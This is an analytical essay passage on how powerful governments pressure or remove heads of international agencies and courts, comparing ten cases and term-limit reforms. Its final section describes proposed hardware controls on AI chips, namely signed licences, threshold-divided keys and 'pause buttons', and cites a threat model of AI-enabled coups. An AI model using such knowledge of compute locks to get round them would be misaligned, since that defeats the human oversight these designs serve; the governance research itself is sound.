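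A Western diplomat told Reuters just before the Board met that Washington was backing ElBaradei "in exchange for what it hopes will be a tougher stance on Iran". Other diplomats denied that he had made a deal, according to Dawn's *ElBaradei reappointed head of IAEA* (2005). Both claims could be true, because Washington could have hoped for a change that he had not promised. ElBaradei said that he and Rice had not discussed his election, and that he listened to every member state and then did what he thought was objective and impartial.

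Rice had little to bargain with. The United States had no votes on the Board besides its own, and it had reportedly decided to give way before ElBaradei arrived. It could still offer him better relations with the country that paid about a quarter of his agency's budget. American diplomats reminded him of that contribution, according to Reid in *The Man from Vienna*. Rice and ElBaradei could therefore have reached a quiet understanding, but only they could fully describe the conversation, and both had reasons to deny that they had reached one.

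His public statements at the time don't show a move towards the firmer line on Iran that Washington wanted. On 13 June he said that "the ball is very much in Iran's court", but he had used almost the same words on 1 March, while the United States was still trying to replace him (The Washington Times, 2005). He also said in June that Iran was keeping its promise to suspend uranium enrichment. He had not softened his criticism of Washington while his job was in doubt, either. In January he said that he would "not compromise" on the agency's independence (Weymouth, 2005, *Washington Post interview with ElBaradei*). In February he called American policy on Iran and North Korea inconsistent and said that inspectors had found nothing in the previous six months to support claims of a secret Iranian bomb programme (Linzer and Kessler, 2005, *IAEA Head Disputes Claims on Iran Arms*).

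Pressure on Iran increased after ElBaradei's reappointment. His deputy was due to give the Board a tough report that same week, and in September Britain, France and Germany decided, with American support, that it was time to report Iran to the Security Council. But the deputy's report came from an investigation that was already two years old, and governments made the September decision, as ElBaradei had always said they should.

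ElBaradei's conduct over the next four years is the best evidence that he had not struck a bargain. He said publicly that Iran had largely learned how to enrich uranium and that nobody could take the knowledge away. Gregory Schulte, the US ambassador to the IAEA, relayed Washington's complaint that such remarks undermined the effort to make Iran stop. ElBaradei told Schulte to inform Rice that he was "equally disappointed" that she had missed his point that her strategy was failing. Adler's *Uncovering Nuclear Deception* takes this exchange from ElBaradei's memoir, in which he had every reason to portray himself as defiant. He also claimed in the memoir that he had sought the third term to stand up to American "bullying", but in January 2005 he had spoken of unfinished work on Iran and nuclear smuggling.

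His critics condemn the same behaviour. In 2009 the United States and France accused him of failing to confront Iran with intelligence about weapons work. He replied that he had no proof that the documents were genuine. There were some grounds for caution, since the IAEA's head of inspections had conceded in 2008 that some of the papers contained technical errors, according to Global Issues' *ElBaradei Foes Leak Stories to Pressure His Hand on Iran* (2009). The weapons analyst David Albright, who thought ElBaradei far too cautious, argued in The New York Review of Books that the documents were too detailed for forgery to be likely, and that ElBaradei had let his fear of another war affect a technical assessment. Neither his critics nor his defenders describe him as doing what Washington wanted.

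Washington had meanwhile moved closer to ElBaradei's position. From the spring of 2005 it backed the European negotiations with Iran, and a year later it offered to join direct talks if Iran stopped enriching uranium, according to NYU School of Law's *What Price, Peace?*. Bolton complained in 2007 that Rice had changed Iran policy after taking office, as the Los Angeles Times' *Bombing North Korea in Syria?* reported. Because the administration was starting to support negotiation, it had less reason to fight its allies over ElBaradei, who recommended the same approach.

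The choice of director general still affected how the IAEA judged Iran. ElBaradei left at the end of his third term in 2009. In February 2010 his successor, Yukiya Amano, wrote in his first report on Iran that the intelligence raised concerns about possible work on a nuclear payload for a missile, a step further than ElBaradei had been willing to go.

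## Other contested heads and what decided their cases

Boutros-Ghali and Bustani lost their posts, and ElBaradei kept his. The three contests differed in voting rules, timing and the quality of the accusations, so almost any explanation can be made to fit them. Seven more cases rule out some explanations. The Soviet Union applied the pressure in one of them, so the sample is not limited to American pressure.

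### Hammarskjöld and the Soviet Union

Dag Hammarskjöld, the Swedish secretary-general, was midway through his second term when he fell out with Moscow over the Congo. The Soviet Union accused him of using the UN troops sent there in July 1960 against the prime minister, Patrice Lumumba. On 20 September the General Assembly backed the operation by 70 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. Three days later Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, first proposed the committee of three that Moscow would propose again in 1961, and on 3 October he called on Hammarskjöld to resign. Hammarskjöld answered that he would stay as long as the other nations wanted him.

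After news of Lumumba's murder broke in February 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it no longer recognized Hammarskjöld as secretary-general. It also refused to pay for the Congo operation. He was still in office when he died that September. He had the support of the United States and most smaller countries. The UN Charter also has no procedure for dismissing a secretary-general, so Moscow could not use its veto against him until his term ended in April 1963. It would almost certainly have vetoed a third term.

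### M'Bow and the states that left UNESCO

Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow of Senegal ran UNESCO from 1974 to 1987. The Reagan administration complained of politicized programmes, hostility to a free press and uncontrolled spending. The United States left at the end of 1984, which removed a quarter of UNESCO's budget, and Britain and Singapore left a year later.

M'Bow stayed on, and the governments most opposed to him could no longer vote on his reappointment. In 1987 he sought a third term and led the early ballots in the 50-member Executive Board, but he could not win a majority. Some of the remaining Western members were threatening to leave as well. He withdrew, and the Board nominated Federico Mayor, a Spanish biochemist. The earlier departures probably hurt M'Bow by making the new threats believable. But leaving was a slow way to remove him, and the United States had no say in UNESCO until it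 rejoined in 2003.

### Watson, Robinson and Hansen

Robert Watson, a British-born atmospheric scientist, chaired the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. Governments elect the chair, although the chair does not run a secretariat. In February 2001 an ExxonMobil lobbyist asked the White House in a memo whether the United States could have Watson replaced. The following year the Bush administration backed Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist. Pachauri won by 76 votes to 49 on 19 April 2002, three days before the OPCW dismissed Bustani.

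The memo does not explain Pachauri's 76 votes. Many developing countries wanted one of their own to chair the panel for the first time, and he was already a vice-chair. The oil industry also gained little from the change, because under Pachauri the panel concluded in 2007 that warming of the climate was "unequivocal".

Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, became UN high commissioner for human rights in 1997. The secretary-general nominates the commissioner and the General Assembly approves the choice, so a government can prevent a renewal by persuading the secretary-general not to propose it. In March 2001 Robinson announced that she would leave after her first term, but Secretary-General Kofi Annan persuaded her to stay another year. That September the United States and Israel walked out of the UN racism conference in Durban, where she was presiding. She then criticized the treatment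 of prisoners at Guantánamo Bay and the civilian deaths in Afghanistan. By 2002 she was willing to continue, but the United States opposed a further extension and Annan did not propose one. Her earlier wish to leave makes it hard to say how much the American opposition mattered.

Peter Hansen, a Dane, had run UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, for nine years when his appointment ended in March 2005. The secretary-general chooses UNRWA's head without a vote of the Assembly. In October 2004 Hansen told a Canadian broadcaster that he was sure there were Hamas members on the agency's payroll and that he did not see this as a crime. His critics in Israel and the US Congress used the remark against him. He wanted to stay, but Annan did not renew his appointment. The United States was UNRWA's largest donor, and Annan was under attack in Washington over corruption in the UN's oil-for-food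 programme for Iraq. Still, Annan might have wanted a change after nine years anyway.

### Volker Türk's second term

Volker Türk, an Austrian lawyer, took over Robinson's old post as UN High Commissioner for Human Rights in October 2022. He criticized Russia's war in Ukraine and Israel's conduct in Gaza, and called for investigations into deaths in American immigration custody. All three governments opposed a second term, according to Reuters' *UN assembly approves four-year extension in mandate of rights chief* (2026). António Guterres proposed one anyway on 17 July 2026, and the General Assembly approved it a week later. No previous commissioner had served two full terms (Ultes, *Vote of the UN General Assembly to reappoint Volker Türk*, 2026).

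The Assembly voted three times that afternoon, according to the United Nations' *After Heated Debate, General Assembly Reappoints UN High Commission for Human Rights*.

| Proposal, 24 July 2026 | For | Against | Abstaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States: postpone the decision | 27 | 63 | 47 |
| Russia: extend Türk's term only to the end of 2026 | 19 | 71 | 52 |
| Guterres: a full second term to October 2030 | 144 | 10 | 13 |

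The last vote makes Türk look safer than he was. The American motion needed only a simple majority of members present and voting, according to the record in the United Nations' *General Assembly*. If the 47 abstaining states had supported it, it would have passed by 74 votes to 63. If the 52 states that abstained on the Russian proposal had supported it, it would have tied at 71, one vote short of passing. Abstentions helped to remove Bustani because his opponents far outnumbered his defenders among the states that voted. Türk's opponents were the smaller group, so abstentions did not help them.

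Russia's representative told Türk afterwards that 71 delegations was "exactly the mandate you have". This is unfair to the 144 governments that voted for him, but many of them would evidently not have minded leaving the choice to the next secretary-general. There was a decent argument for doing so, since Guterres was leaving in December but filling the post until 2030. Peru abstained on the grounds that this could limit his successor's room for manoeuvre. The American representative called the appointment "classic UN cronyism" because Türk had worked closely with Guterres.

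Some of Türk's critics thought he had been too timid. Ken Roth, the former head of Human Rights Watch, called him "a disaster" and accused him of abandoning the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, according to ABC News' *UN human rights chief faces opposition in vote to extend his term* (2026). Türk had raised concerns about the Uyghurs and about individual Chinese detainees, but critics said he had not followed up publicly on his predecessor's report about possible crimes against humanity. China voted for him, perhaps because it valued his restraint or simply because it did not want to side with Washington.

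The United States had warned that it would "immediately reassess our engagement, participation, and funding" if the Assembly went ahead. It had already left the UN Human Rights Council for the second time, so it had less participation left to withdraw. The European Union fully backed Türk, and the African group had not objected to his nomination. In the final vote, the United States voted with Russia, Israel, North Korea and six other states.

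Guterres was also in an easier position than Annan had been, with five months left in office and no further term to seek. Annan still had more than four years in office when Robinson left and nearly two when Hansen did, and he needed American cooperation throughout.

### The International Energy Agency

The International Energy Agency (IEA) in Paris publishes forecasts and data that governments use to plan energy policy. Before the 2024 US election, people familiar with the matter expected Donald Trump to push to replace its head, Fatih Birol, according to a Reuters report carried in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *A Second Trump Presidency Would Target IEA's Green Focus, Advisers Say*. But industry insiders told Dabbs and Schonhardt (2025), in *Trump team pushes for ouster of top IEA official*, that the administration wanted to replace Birol's deputy, Mary Warlick, a retired American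 diplomat. An American traditionally holds the deputy's post. A former State Department official said that the Energy Department had tried in March 2025 to get the State Department to agree to push her out.

The United States has publicly threatened to leave the IEA. In February 2026, US energy secretary Chris Wright gave the agency a year to drop its support for net-zero emissions, according to IENE's *US To West's Energy Watchdog* (2026). In September, he was still promising to "reform the IEA" or leave it, according to Offshore Engineer's *US Threatens to Leave IEA Unless Agency Reforms on Climate Issues* (2026).

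Estimates of what the agency would lose vary. Reuters put American dues at about $6 million out of a budget of $22 million, or roughly a quarter. S&P Global cited a letter in which Birol put the American share at 14 percent. The two figures are probably shares of different totals, because the dues go to the regular budget, while the agency also receives voluntary contributions.

In 2025 the IEA brought back a scenario it had dropped in 2020, in which demand for fossil fuels keeps growing. A source close to the agency's discussions called this "an attempt to placate the US a little", according to AFP's *IEA feels the heat as Washington pushes pro-oil agenda* (2025). Birol attributed the change to the data. That year's report also kept the net-zero scenario, as E&E News' *Europe defies Trump team over IEA climate fight* noted. The ministers' meeting of February 2026 ended without a joint communiqué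 for the first time in nine years, and its chair's summary left climate change off the list of priorities, according to press reports collected by Carbon Brief.

Euronews' *COP31* (2026) reported that Birol was still in office in November 2026 and was urging governments at the UN climate conference to electrify faster. The United States is one of the agency's 32 members, and most of the others disagree with it about climate. Birol's current term runs until 2027, so the US government may not think it worth fighting to remove him before then.

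### Ten cases compared

| Head | Form of pressure | Votes the opposing state needed | Its allies | Replacement ready? | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hammarskjöld, 1960–61 | Demand to resign, refusal to recognize him | No dismissal procedure; one veto at renewal | Soviet bloc | No | Stayed until his death |
| M'Bow, 1984–87 | Withdrawal from UNESCO | About half of a 50-member Board, on which it no longer sat | Western members | Yes, by the last ballot | Gave up bid for third term |
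| Boutros-Ghali, 1996 | Veto of second term | Its own | None in the vote | No | Lost the post |
| Watson, 2002 | Support for a rival | A majority of votes cast | Many developing countries | Yes | Lost the election |
| Bustani, 2002 | Dismissal, alleged threat to dues | Two thirds of votes cast | 47 states | No | Dismissed |
| Robinson, 2002 | Opposition to longer service | None if Annan made no proposal | Israel | Yes, before she left | Left after one extra year |
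| Hansen, 2005 | Opposition to longer service | None; Annan decided | Israel | Yes, his deputy | Not renewed |
| ElBaradei, 2005 | Opposition to third term | 12 of 35 | None | No | Reappointed |
| Türk, 2026 | Motion to postpone, threat to funding | Half of votes cast | Nine states, including Russia and Israel | No | Reappointed |
| Birol, 2025–26 | Threat to leave the IEA | Unclear; it is one of 32 members | Few in public | None named | Still in office |

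A veto decided only one of these cases, that of Boutros-Ghali. Five other heads left without one, and the Soviet Union could not use its veto to remove Hammarskjöld in the middle of his term. France also had a veto in 1996 but stopped using it against Annan within days. A veto is very powerful when a term is about to end and the government holding it is willing to be alone in its opposition.

A low voting threshold is a poor guide to the result. The United States fell far short of the low threshold it faced over ElBaradei but easily cleared the high one it faced over Bustani. Thresholds matter when a vote would pass under one rule and fail under another, as in the two votes on Bustani. Most of the other contests were not close enough for the rule to decide the result.

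Threats to funding accompanied both successful and failed attempts to remove agency heads or block their reappointment. Bustani's opponents allegedly used one, and he lost his post. The OPCW was perhaps unusually vulnerable because it was already short of cash. The Assembly heard an open threat in July 2026 and still reappointed Türk by a huge margin. ElBaradei got his third term despite reminders of how much his agency depended on American money. UNESCO lost a quarter of its income, yet M'Bow stayed for almost three more years. A government that has already stopped paying, or seems likely to stop whatever happens, has less to offer in return for a vote.

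Having a successor ready helped the opponents of Watson and M'Bow, because governments were choosing between named people. The opponents of Bustani and Boutros-Ghali did not need one, because the vote was about one person and a search could follow. The lack of a rival helped ElBaradei, but his European supporters had other reasons to keep him.

Support from other governments best explains the outcomes of the contested votes. The United States won against Bustani and Watson, when it had allies, and lost against ElBaradei, when it had none, and Türk, when it had too few. The pattern does not cover Boutros-Ghali, because a single US veto was enough to block him, or Robinson and Hansen, because Annan made the decision. The explanation is also somewhat circular, since the side with more votes wins a vote, and it leaves open why other governments joined the United States.

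Other governments mostly joined these campaigns when they had reasons of their own. Developing countries wanted the IPCC chair. Several governments were unhappy with Bustani's budgets before Washington moved against him, and M'Bow's management had frustrated countries that never left UNESCO. By contrast, America's closest allies saw the campaign against ElBaradei as revenge for Iraq. Twenty-seven countries voted for a delay over the complaint that Guterres was moving too fast, but at least 17 of them did not vote against Türk.

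So a powerful state seems to succeed when it can decide alone, when it has to persuade only one official, or when other governments have their own grievances. This explanation was built from the same ten cases it explains, so the choice of the next IEA director will be a fairer test.

### How long heads normally serve

The complete lists for three offices give a rough idea of how often heads leave early when nobody is campaigning against them. The figures leave out acting heads and anyone still serving an unfinished term, except Guterres, whose ten years are almost over.

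| Office | Heads counted | Shortest service | Median | Longest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UN secretary-general | 9 | 5 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| IAEA director general | 5 | 4 years | 12 years | 20 years |
| UN high commissioner for human rights | 7 | Under 1 year | 4 years | 6 years |

Secretaries-general, who face five possible vetoes, have usually lasted ten years, while human rights commissioners, who face none, have usually lasted four. Commissioners may lose support quickly because their job is to criticize governments. Or the permanent members may veto troublesome candidates for secretary-general before they take office, so that those who get the post are unlikely to provoke a veto later. There are also too few cases to draw a firm conclusion. Sérgio Vieira de Mello, Robinson's successor, served the shortest time of anyone in the table because a bomb in Baghdad killed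 him in August 2003.

### Departures and compromises that go unrecorded

Zeid Ra'ad al-Hussein, the Jordanian diplomat who was human rights commissioner from 2014 to 2018, told his staff that he would not seek a second term because it might involve "bending a knee in supplication". No government had to campaign, make threats or vote to force him out. A list of terms served would show only that he completed four years, and if he had not explained his decision, any sample of public disputes would have missed his case.

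Heads who give in to pressure are even harder to identify, because a director-general who softens a report and then wins a second term leaves the same record as one whom nobody pressed. We therefore can't estimate from the ten cases how often pressure works. The cases probably overrepresent officials who resist, since a public contest usually begins only after a quiet request has failed.

The other difficulty is that some of these heads may have deserved to go because they performed poorly. Complaints that predate the quarrel are some evidence of a real problem, especially if they come from governments with no stake in the quarrel. The OPCW Council's 2001 questions about Bustani's financial management partly meet that test. The charges against ElBaradei are much weaker, because even the intercepted calls did not support them. There is little to examine for Robinson and Hansen, because Annan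 could let their appointments end without giving a reason.

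## How the fear of losing office affects decisions

An official who expects a powerful government to punish a decision may avoid making it even if the government has said nothing. This is called anticipatory compliance, and it requires only a good guess about what the government wants and what it might do. The absence of removals therefore does not prove that agency heads were independent.

### The cost of defiance

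Suppose the head of an agency is in a first five-year term and has to decide whether to publish a report that a powerful state dislikes. The head has an 80 percent chance of a second term if the report is shelved and a 20 percent chance if it is published. Publishing therefore lowers the chance of a second term by 60 percentage points, for an expected loss of 0.6 × 5, or three years in office. In general, the expected loss from a defiant decision is the rise in the chance of losing a further term multiplied by what that term is worth to the official. A head who weighs only this loss against the value of getting the report out will publish if the report matters more to them than three years in the job.

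How much the risk of losing office rises depends on who decides on reappointment. A veto can make a secretary-general's defeat nearly certain, whereas ElBaradei's actual risk was much lower than the American campaign made it seem. But officials act on the risk they perceive, so news of a dismissal at one agency can make the heads of others more careful, even if their own rules protect them better.

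The number of heads who lose their posts is a poor measure of this pressure. Suppose 100 heads all want to publish such a report, with the same chances as before. If no state punishes them, each has an 80 percent chance of a second term whether or not they publish.

| What the 100 heads do | Publish | Give way | Lose the second term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No punishment, all publish | 100 | 0 | 20 |
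| Punishment, half publish | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Punishment, five publish | 5 | 95 | 23 |
| Punishment, none publish | 0 | 100 | 20 |

The same number of heads lose their posts when all 100 give way as when all 100 are free to do as they like. Losses are highest when many heads resist, although the powerful state gets its way less often.

An agency head on a non-renewable term has no further term to lose, but can still be dismissed during the current one, as Bustani was in his last permitted term. If a head has five years left and a defiant decision makes dismissal 5 percentage points more likely, the expected loss is a quarter of a year in office. The decision would have to make dismissal 60 points more likely for the expected loss to reach three years, as in the first example.

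A longer term may make dismissal more likely. Guim (2017) argues in *Judicial Trilemma Visits Latin American Judicial Politics* that attacking a judge who will soon leave may not be worth the political trouble, whereas replacing one with life tenure may be. He discusses Ecuador, where Congress removed most of the Supreme Court in December 2004, although its judges had no fixed terms. By the same logic, a government that could wait out a five-year term might try to dismiss an agency head with a single term of seven or nine years.

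The model also leaves out much of what officials care about. Some do not want another term. Zeid Ra'ad al-Hussein decided not to seek one, so he had no reappointment to lose by defying governments. Others gain from resisting. ElBaradei and the IAEA won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2005, four months after the United States gave up trying to replace him. An official who does what a government wants may also simply agree with it. To separate fear from agreement, researchers need to compare many similar decisions by the same people, some made with a further term at stake and some without.

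### Judges at the European Court of Human Rights

Agency heads rarely make enough comparable decisions to test whether the fear of losing office affects their choices, but international judges do. Larsson, Squatrito and colleagues (2022), in *Selection and Appointment in International Adjudication*, reviewed the rules of 24 permanent international courts and found that 16 expressly allow reappointment. They also cite studies of American state courts, where the wish to stay on the bench influences how judges decide.

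The European Court of Human Rights is especially useful for studying how the fear of losing office affects decisions. It has one judge for each member state, who normally sits in cases against that state. The state's government nominates three candidates, and a parliamentary assembly elects one of them. Until 2010, judges served six-year terms and could seek another only if their government nominated them again. The court also publishes dissents, so a government could see whether its judge had voted against it.

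Voeten (2008) analysed these dissents in *The Impartiality of International Judges* and found some evidence that judges with insecure careers were more likely to favour their own government when it was a party. He found no evidence that judges systematically voted along cultural or geopolitical lines. Judges differed most clearly in how far they thought the court should defer to governments. Judges from formerly socialist countries were more likely to find violations by their own governments, which is hard to explain by fear of losing the job.

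Such voting patterns alone can't show that judges were afraid of losing office, because a government that wants a sympathetic judge can choose one at the start. Voeten's earlier study of the same court, *The Politics of International Judicial Appointments*, found that judges differed mainly in how activist or restrained they were, and that neither their countries' legal cultures nor their countries' human rights records explained the difference. According to Larsson and colleagues, some governments that think the court is too activist have since begun to appoint more restrained judges. A restrained judge might side with the government just as often with life tenure.

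In 2010 the European Court of Human Rights moved to single nine-year terms, which made it possible to separate the two explanations. The new rule applied immediately to judges already serving, so the same people, chosen by the same governments, could no longer win another term. Stiansen's *Institutional Reform and Judicial Behaviour in the European Court of Human Rights* found that these judges became less likely to side with the state that had nominated them, and the difference was statistically significant. His published 2022 study reached the same conclusion.

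This is the best evidence that the prospect of reappointment itself changes decisions. The court also gained a panel to screen candidates in 2010, but new screening can't explain a change among judges who already had their seats. Longer terms might explain part of the change, since the reform also extended the terms of judges still in their first. Stiansen therefore measured the combined effect of more time in office and no renewal. Supporters of a single long term for agency heads propose a similar combination.

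Votes are a rather crude measure of independence, because a judge who votes with the government may have good legal reasons. *Judicial independence and impartiality* (Molbæk-Steensig and Quemy, 2023) instead examines the arguments in judges' separate opinions. After single terms began, judges wrote more of these opinions, and more of them criticized the judge's own state while fewer defended it. Judges on single terms were also more likely to treat a violation as part of a wider problem and to advise their governments on how to fix it. New judges may have differed from their predecessors in ways unrelated to their terms, so this comparison isolates the effect of single terms less well than Stiansen's does. Still, the two studies used different evidence and found results in the same direction.

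Both studies may miss some of the pressure on judges. Molbæk-Steensig points out that governments can also pressure their judges in cases against other states. A government that wants to keep its own surveillance law, for example, has an interest in how the court rules on a similar law elsewhere. If judges yielded in those cases too, a comparison of how they treated their own state would understate the problem.

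### What secrecy can hide

Governments would find it harder to punish individual judges if they could not tell how each had voted. Judges at the Court of Justice of the European Union serve renewable six-year terms, but the court does not reveal their votes or publish dissents. In 2017, after interviewing 19 current and former judges at four international courts, Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack called the choice behind such arrangements the "judicial trilemma". They argued that a court can have at most two of three things in full: independence from governments, accountability to them through reappointment, and transparency about how each judge voted.

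The EU court gave up transparency, while the Strasbourg court kept its published dissents and ended reappointment in 2010. Until then, Strasbourg judges had both renewable terms and public votes, the combination that Dunoff and Pollack considered most dangerous to independence. They argued that this combination was risky and that judges knew it, but did not claim that every judge gave in to pressure.

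Secrecy protects judges less well than the trilemma suggests. In *Shaping the bench*, Hermansen and Naurin found that governments considered both a judge's ideology and the judge's influence on the case law when deciding on reappointments to the EU court. Secret votes did not stop governments from dropping judges whose outlook they disliked. A high rate of reappointment is also hard to interpret, since judges may have adapted to what their governments wanted. But Hermansen and Naurin question the common belief that renewable terms simply weaken independence, and their earlier draft (2022) described renewal as an incentive for judges to perform well. A government has a legitimate reason to replace a judge who does little work, and a single term removes that option.

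The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) hears appeals in trade disputes. Its seven members served four-year terms, renewable once. Any individual opinions in its reports were anonymous, but the names of the three members who heard each appeal were public. In May 2016 the United States refused to support a second term for one member, Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean law professor. It objected to several rulings he had helped make, arguing that they went beyond what was needed to settle the disputes. WTO countries appoint Appellate Body members by consensus, so the American objection was enough to block him.

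The United States had a respectable argument about the proper role of an appeals body, and its criticism extended beyond its own defeats to a ruling in a dispute between Panama and Argentina. But Chang had been only one of three people responsible for each ruling, and nobody outside knew what he had argued in private. The other Appellate Body members protested that linking reappointment to particular cases would endanger their independence. Any member still hoping for a second term now knew that Washington was prepared to hold a panel's reasoning against an individual. It is much harder to establish whether this changed later rulings, because there was no group of unaffected members for comparison.

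Single terms would have spared Chang this contest but would not have saved the Appellate Body, because the United States went on to block new appointments as well. By December 2019 too few members were left to hear appeals. Zimbabwe had done much the same to the tribunal of the Southern African Development Community, which could no longer take new cases. Larsson and colleagues suggest letting judges stay until a successor arrives, as the EU court does. This keeps a court working, though a judge who stays on without a fixed end date may again depend on governments' goodwill.

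### From judges to agency heads

Like judges on renewable terms, most agency heads depend on governments to stay in office. Judges on the European Court of Human Rights, when their terms were renewable, depended mainly on their home government. A UN secretary-general is in a similar position because any of five governments can veto the appointment, while an IAEA director general can usually offend a single state without losing office.

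Agency heads are also easier to blame than judges, because a director-general signs the report, while a judge casts one vote among several. Secrecy offers an agency head little protection because everyone can see the head's decisions, so the choice is mostly between independence and accountability through renewal.

Judges are also usually safer from dismissal than agency heads. At most of the courts that Larsson and colleagues reviewed, only the other judges can remove a colleague, while governments have full control of removal at six. Governments themselves voted on Bustani's dismissal. Moving from renewable to single terms might therefore do less for an agency head than it did for the judges in Strasbourg, because the agency head would still be more exposed to dismissal during the term.

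An agency head still needs governments even when reappointment is no longer possible. Unlike a judge, who can rule against a state and go on to the next case, a secretary-general has to keep asking that state for money, troops and support in the Security Council. Kofi Annan was in his second and last term when he let Mary Robinson and Peter Hansen go, so fear for his own reappointment can hardly explain either decision. The Strasbourg studies make it likely that renewable terms also affect agency heads, but they can't show by how much.

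### One seven-year term

Brian Urquhart and Erskine Childers, two former UN officials, proposed a single seven-year term for the secretary-general in *A World in Need of Leadership* (1990). They wanted the secretary-general to be able to plan for the long term without the pressures of seeking re-election. Javier Pérez de Cuéllar and Annan, who each served two terms as secretary-general, also favoured a single seven-year term. Annan did so in a 2015 article with Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former prime minister of Norway.

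A single seven-year term would be a compromise between the five years that every secretary-general can expect and the ten that most have served. Secretaries-general now usually spend the first half of their time in office with a second term at stake. A single term would free them of that concern from the first day. It would also have left the United States with no reappointment of Boutros-Ghali to veto in 1996, but he would have stayed until the end of 1998, and Washington might have tried harder to make him resign.

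The main drawback of a single seven-year term is weaker accountability. If members choose badly, they have to wait seven years instead of five for a chance to replace the secretary-general. They would still control the budget and could still question the secretary-general, but neither power gives them a regular chance to replace an honest person who is bad at the job. Single terms also deprive an organization of experience and may deter good candidates who want to stay longer. Larsson and colleagues found no research on whether either problem occurs at international courts.

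Critics also worry about a weak final period, when governments stop making agreements with someone who is about to leave. This is a drawback, but the second of two terms ends the same way. If the last two years are weak, they take up 20 percent of a ten-year tenure and 29 percent of a seven-year one. The difference is worth accepting if the agency head is substantially more independent in the earlier years.

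Hopes of a later job are harder to deal with. Stiansen notes that governments can reward loyal judges with other prestigious offices, and the same is true of agency heads. In the model, the chance of such a job replaces the second term. If pleasing a government made a five-year post elsewhere 20 percentage points more likely, defying it would mean losing an average of one year in office, a third of the loss in the first example. The General Assembly's 1946 resolution on the secretary-general's terms addressed part of this problem. It called it desirable that no member offer a retiring secretary-general a government position, at least immediately, if confidential knowledge from the UN could embarrass other members. But that advice concerned confidential information, and it did not cover jobs at foundations, universities or other international organizations.

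A single-term limit would also work only if the secretary-general believed it would hold. The 1946 resolution left the Assembly and the Security Council free to change the length of later terms, so they could introduce a seven-year term without amending the Charter, and presumably reverse the change just as easily. A secretary-general who thought a popular incumbent might get an exception would still have a reason to please the permanent members, and the Assembly's extension of Trygve Lie's term in 1950 makes an exception more plausible.

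Campaigners again proposed limiting the secretary-general to a single term before the 2025–26 selection, but governments kept the existing rule, so the next secretary-general will probably be able to seek a second term in 2031. The permanent members have little reason to want a change, since the rule gives each of them a say over an incumbent's future halfway through the usual ten years. If the deadlock leads them to extend António Guterres's term for a few months at a time, they will have that say much more often.

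## Whether the cases apply to holders of AI compute keys

An agency head depends on governments to admit inspectors, read reports and pay dues. The holder of a compute authorization key would have more direct power, because certain AI chips would stop working without the holder's signature. Nobody has this power today, because engineers have not yet built the chips it requires. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 describe how it could work, but they cover in much less detail who would choose the holders and could replace them.

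### How a chip could require permission

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives a detailed design based on public-key cryptography, in which a secret private key produces signatures and a matching public key checks them. The manufacturer builds the public key into the chip's circuits, and the authorizer keeps the private key elsewhere. To get permission, the chip generates a new random number and sends it to the authorizer, who grants a licence by signing that number. The chip checks the signature, and it rejects old licences because they match old random numbers. If the licence is valid, the chip adds a set number of operations to its allowance. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and the chip stops when the allowance reaches zero.

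The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers up, so the chip works only if someone has recently approved its use. Petrie chose this arrangement because a shutdown command might never reach an offline chip. Each chip would contain thousands of these small locks, each controlling an essential part of its calculations. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1 percent of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. A licence might last for days, so that a broken connection would not immediately shut down a data centre.

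*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader system that would seal the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. This processor could let ordinary work run but require a licence for a very large training run, the process that creates a new AI model. Its rules would arrive as signed updates, perhaps every three months, and a chip without a current update would stop working.

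A licence resembles a fixed term of office because it expires unless someone renews it. Opponents only have to block the renewal, as with the reappointment of a director-general.

### Dividing the key

A threshold scheme divides the private key among *n* holders so that any *k* of them can sign together, but fewer cannot. The simplest version, with *k* = 2, uses a straight line. The private key is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets a different point elsewhere on the line. Two points determine a line, so any two holders can work out where it crosses. A single point is consistent with every possible crossing, so one holder learns nothing about the key. For *k* = 5, the scheme uses a curve that takes five points to determine.

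The holders should never reassemble the key, because anyone who saw it could sign alone. Instead, each holder's computer produces a partial signature from its own share, and *k* of these combine into a complete one. IPTF, a group within the Ethereum blockchain project, notes that the result looks like a signature from a single key. A government therefore could not tell from the signature alone which five of nine holders had signed. This could protect them somewhat, as secret votes protect judges at the EU court.

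*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) illustrated shared control over AI systems with a simple example, a computer that needs several users' passwords before it will run. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry and colleagues (2024) described chips that would start a large job only after all required parties had signed. They compared this to permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons that need more than one authorized person to open them. They called their version speculative and thought only extreme scenarios might justify it.

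Interest in divided keys comes partly from the fear that AI could help a small group seize power. A coup normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could do much of these people's work and so remove an important check. A divided key would partly restore it, because several people would have to agree before the machines could run. Petrie and colleagues worry that one country could gain such a lead in AI that its rivals would attack to stop it. They suggest that chips could require several governments' approval for large training runs.

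Sastry and colleagues also warned that shared control of compute gives everyone with a veto enormous power over a new technology, even as it makes it harder for one party to act recklessly. Key holders would need to know enough about a training run to judge it, but the developer might want to keep the details secret.

### What exists today

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of controlling AI hardware on a four-point readiness scale. Shared signing of training runs got the lowest rating, "speculative", because nobody had built a prototype. Ansari also found no settled answer to how signatories should be chosen or what should happen if one does not respond.

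Locks built into chips did slightly better, but they still need research. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to spread widely, for a total of five and a half to eight years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that the approval of individual workloads is two to five years away. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) supports a "pause button" for AI but acknowledges that the sealed chips it favours are not yet available.

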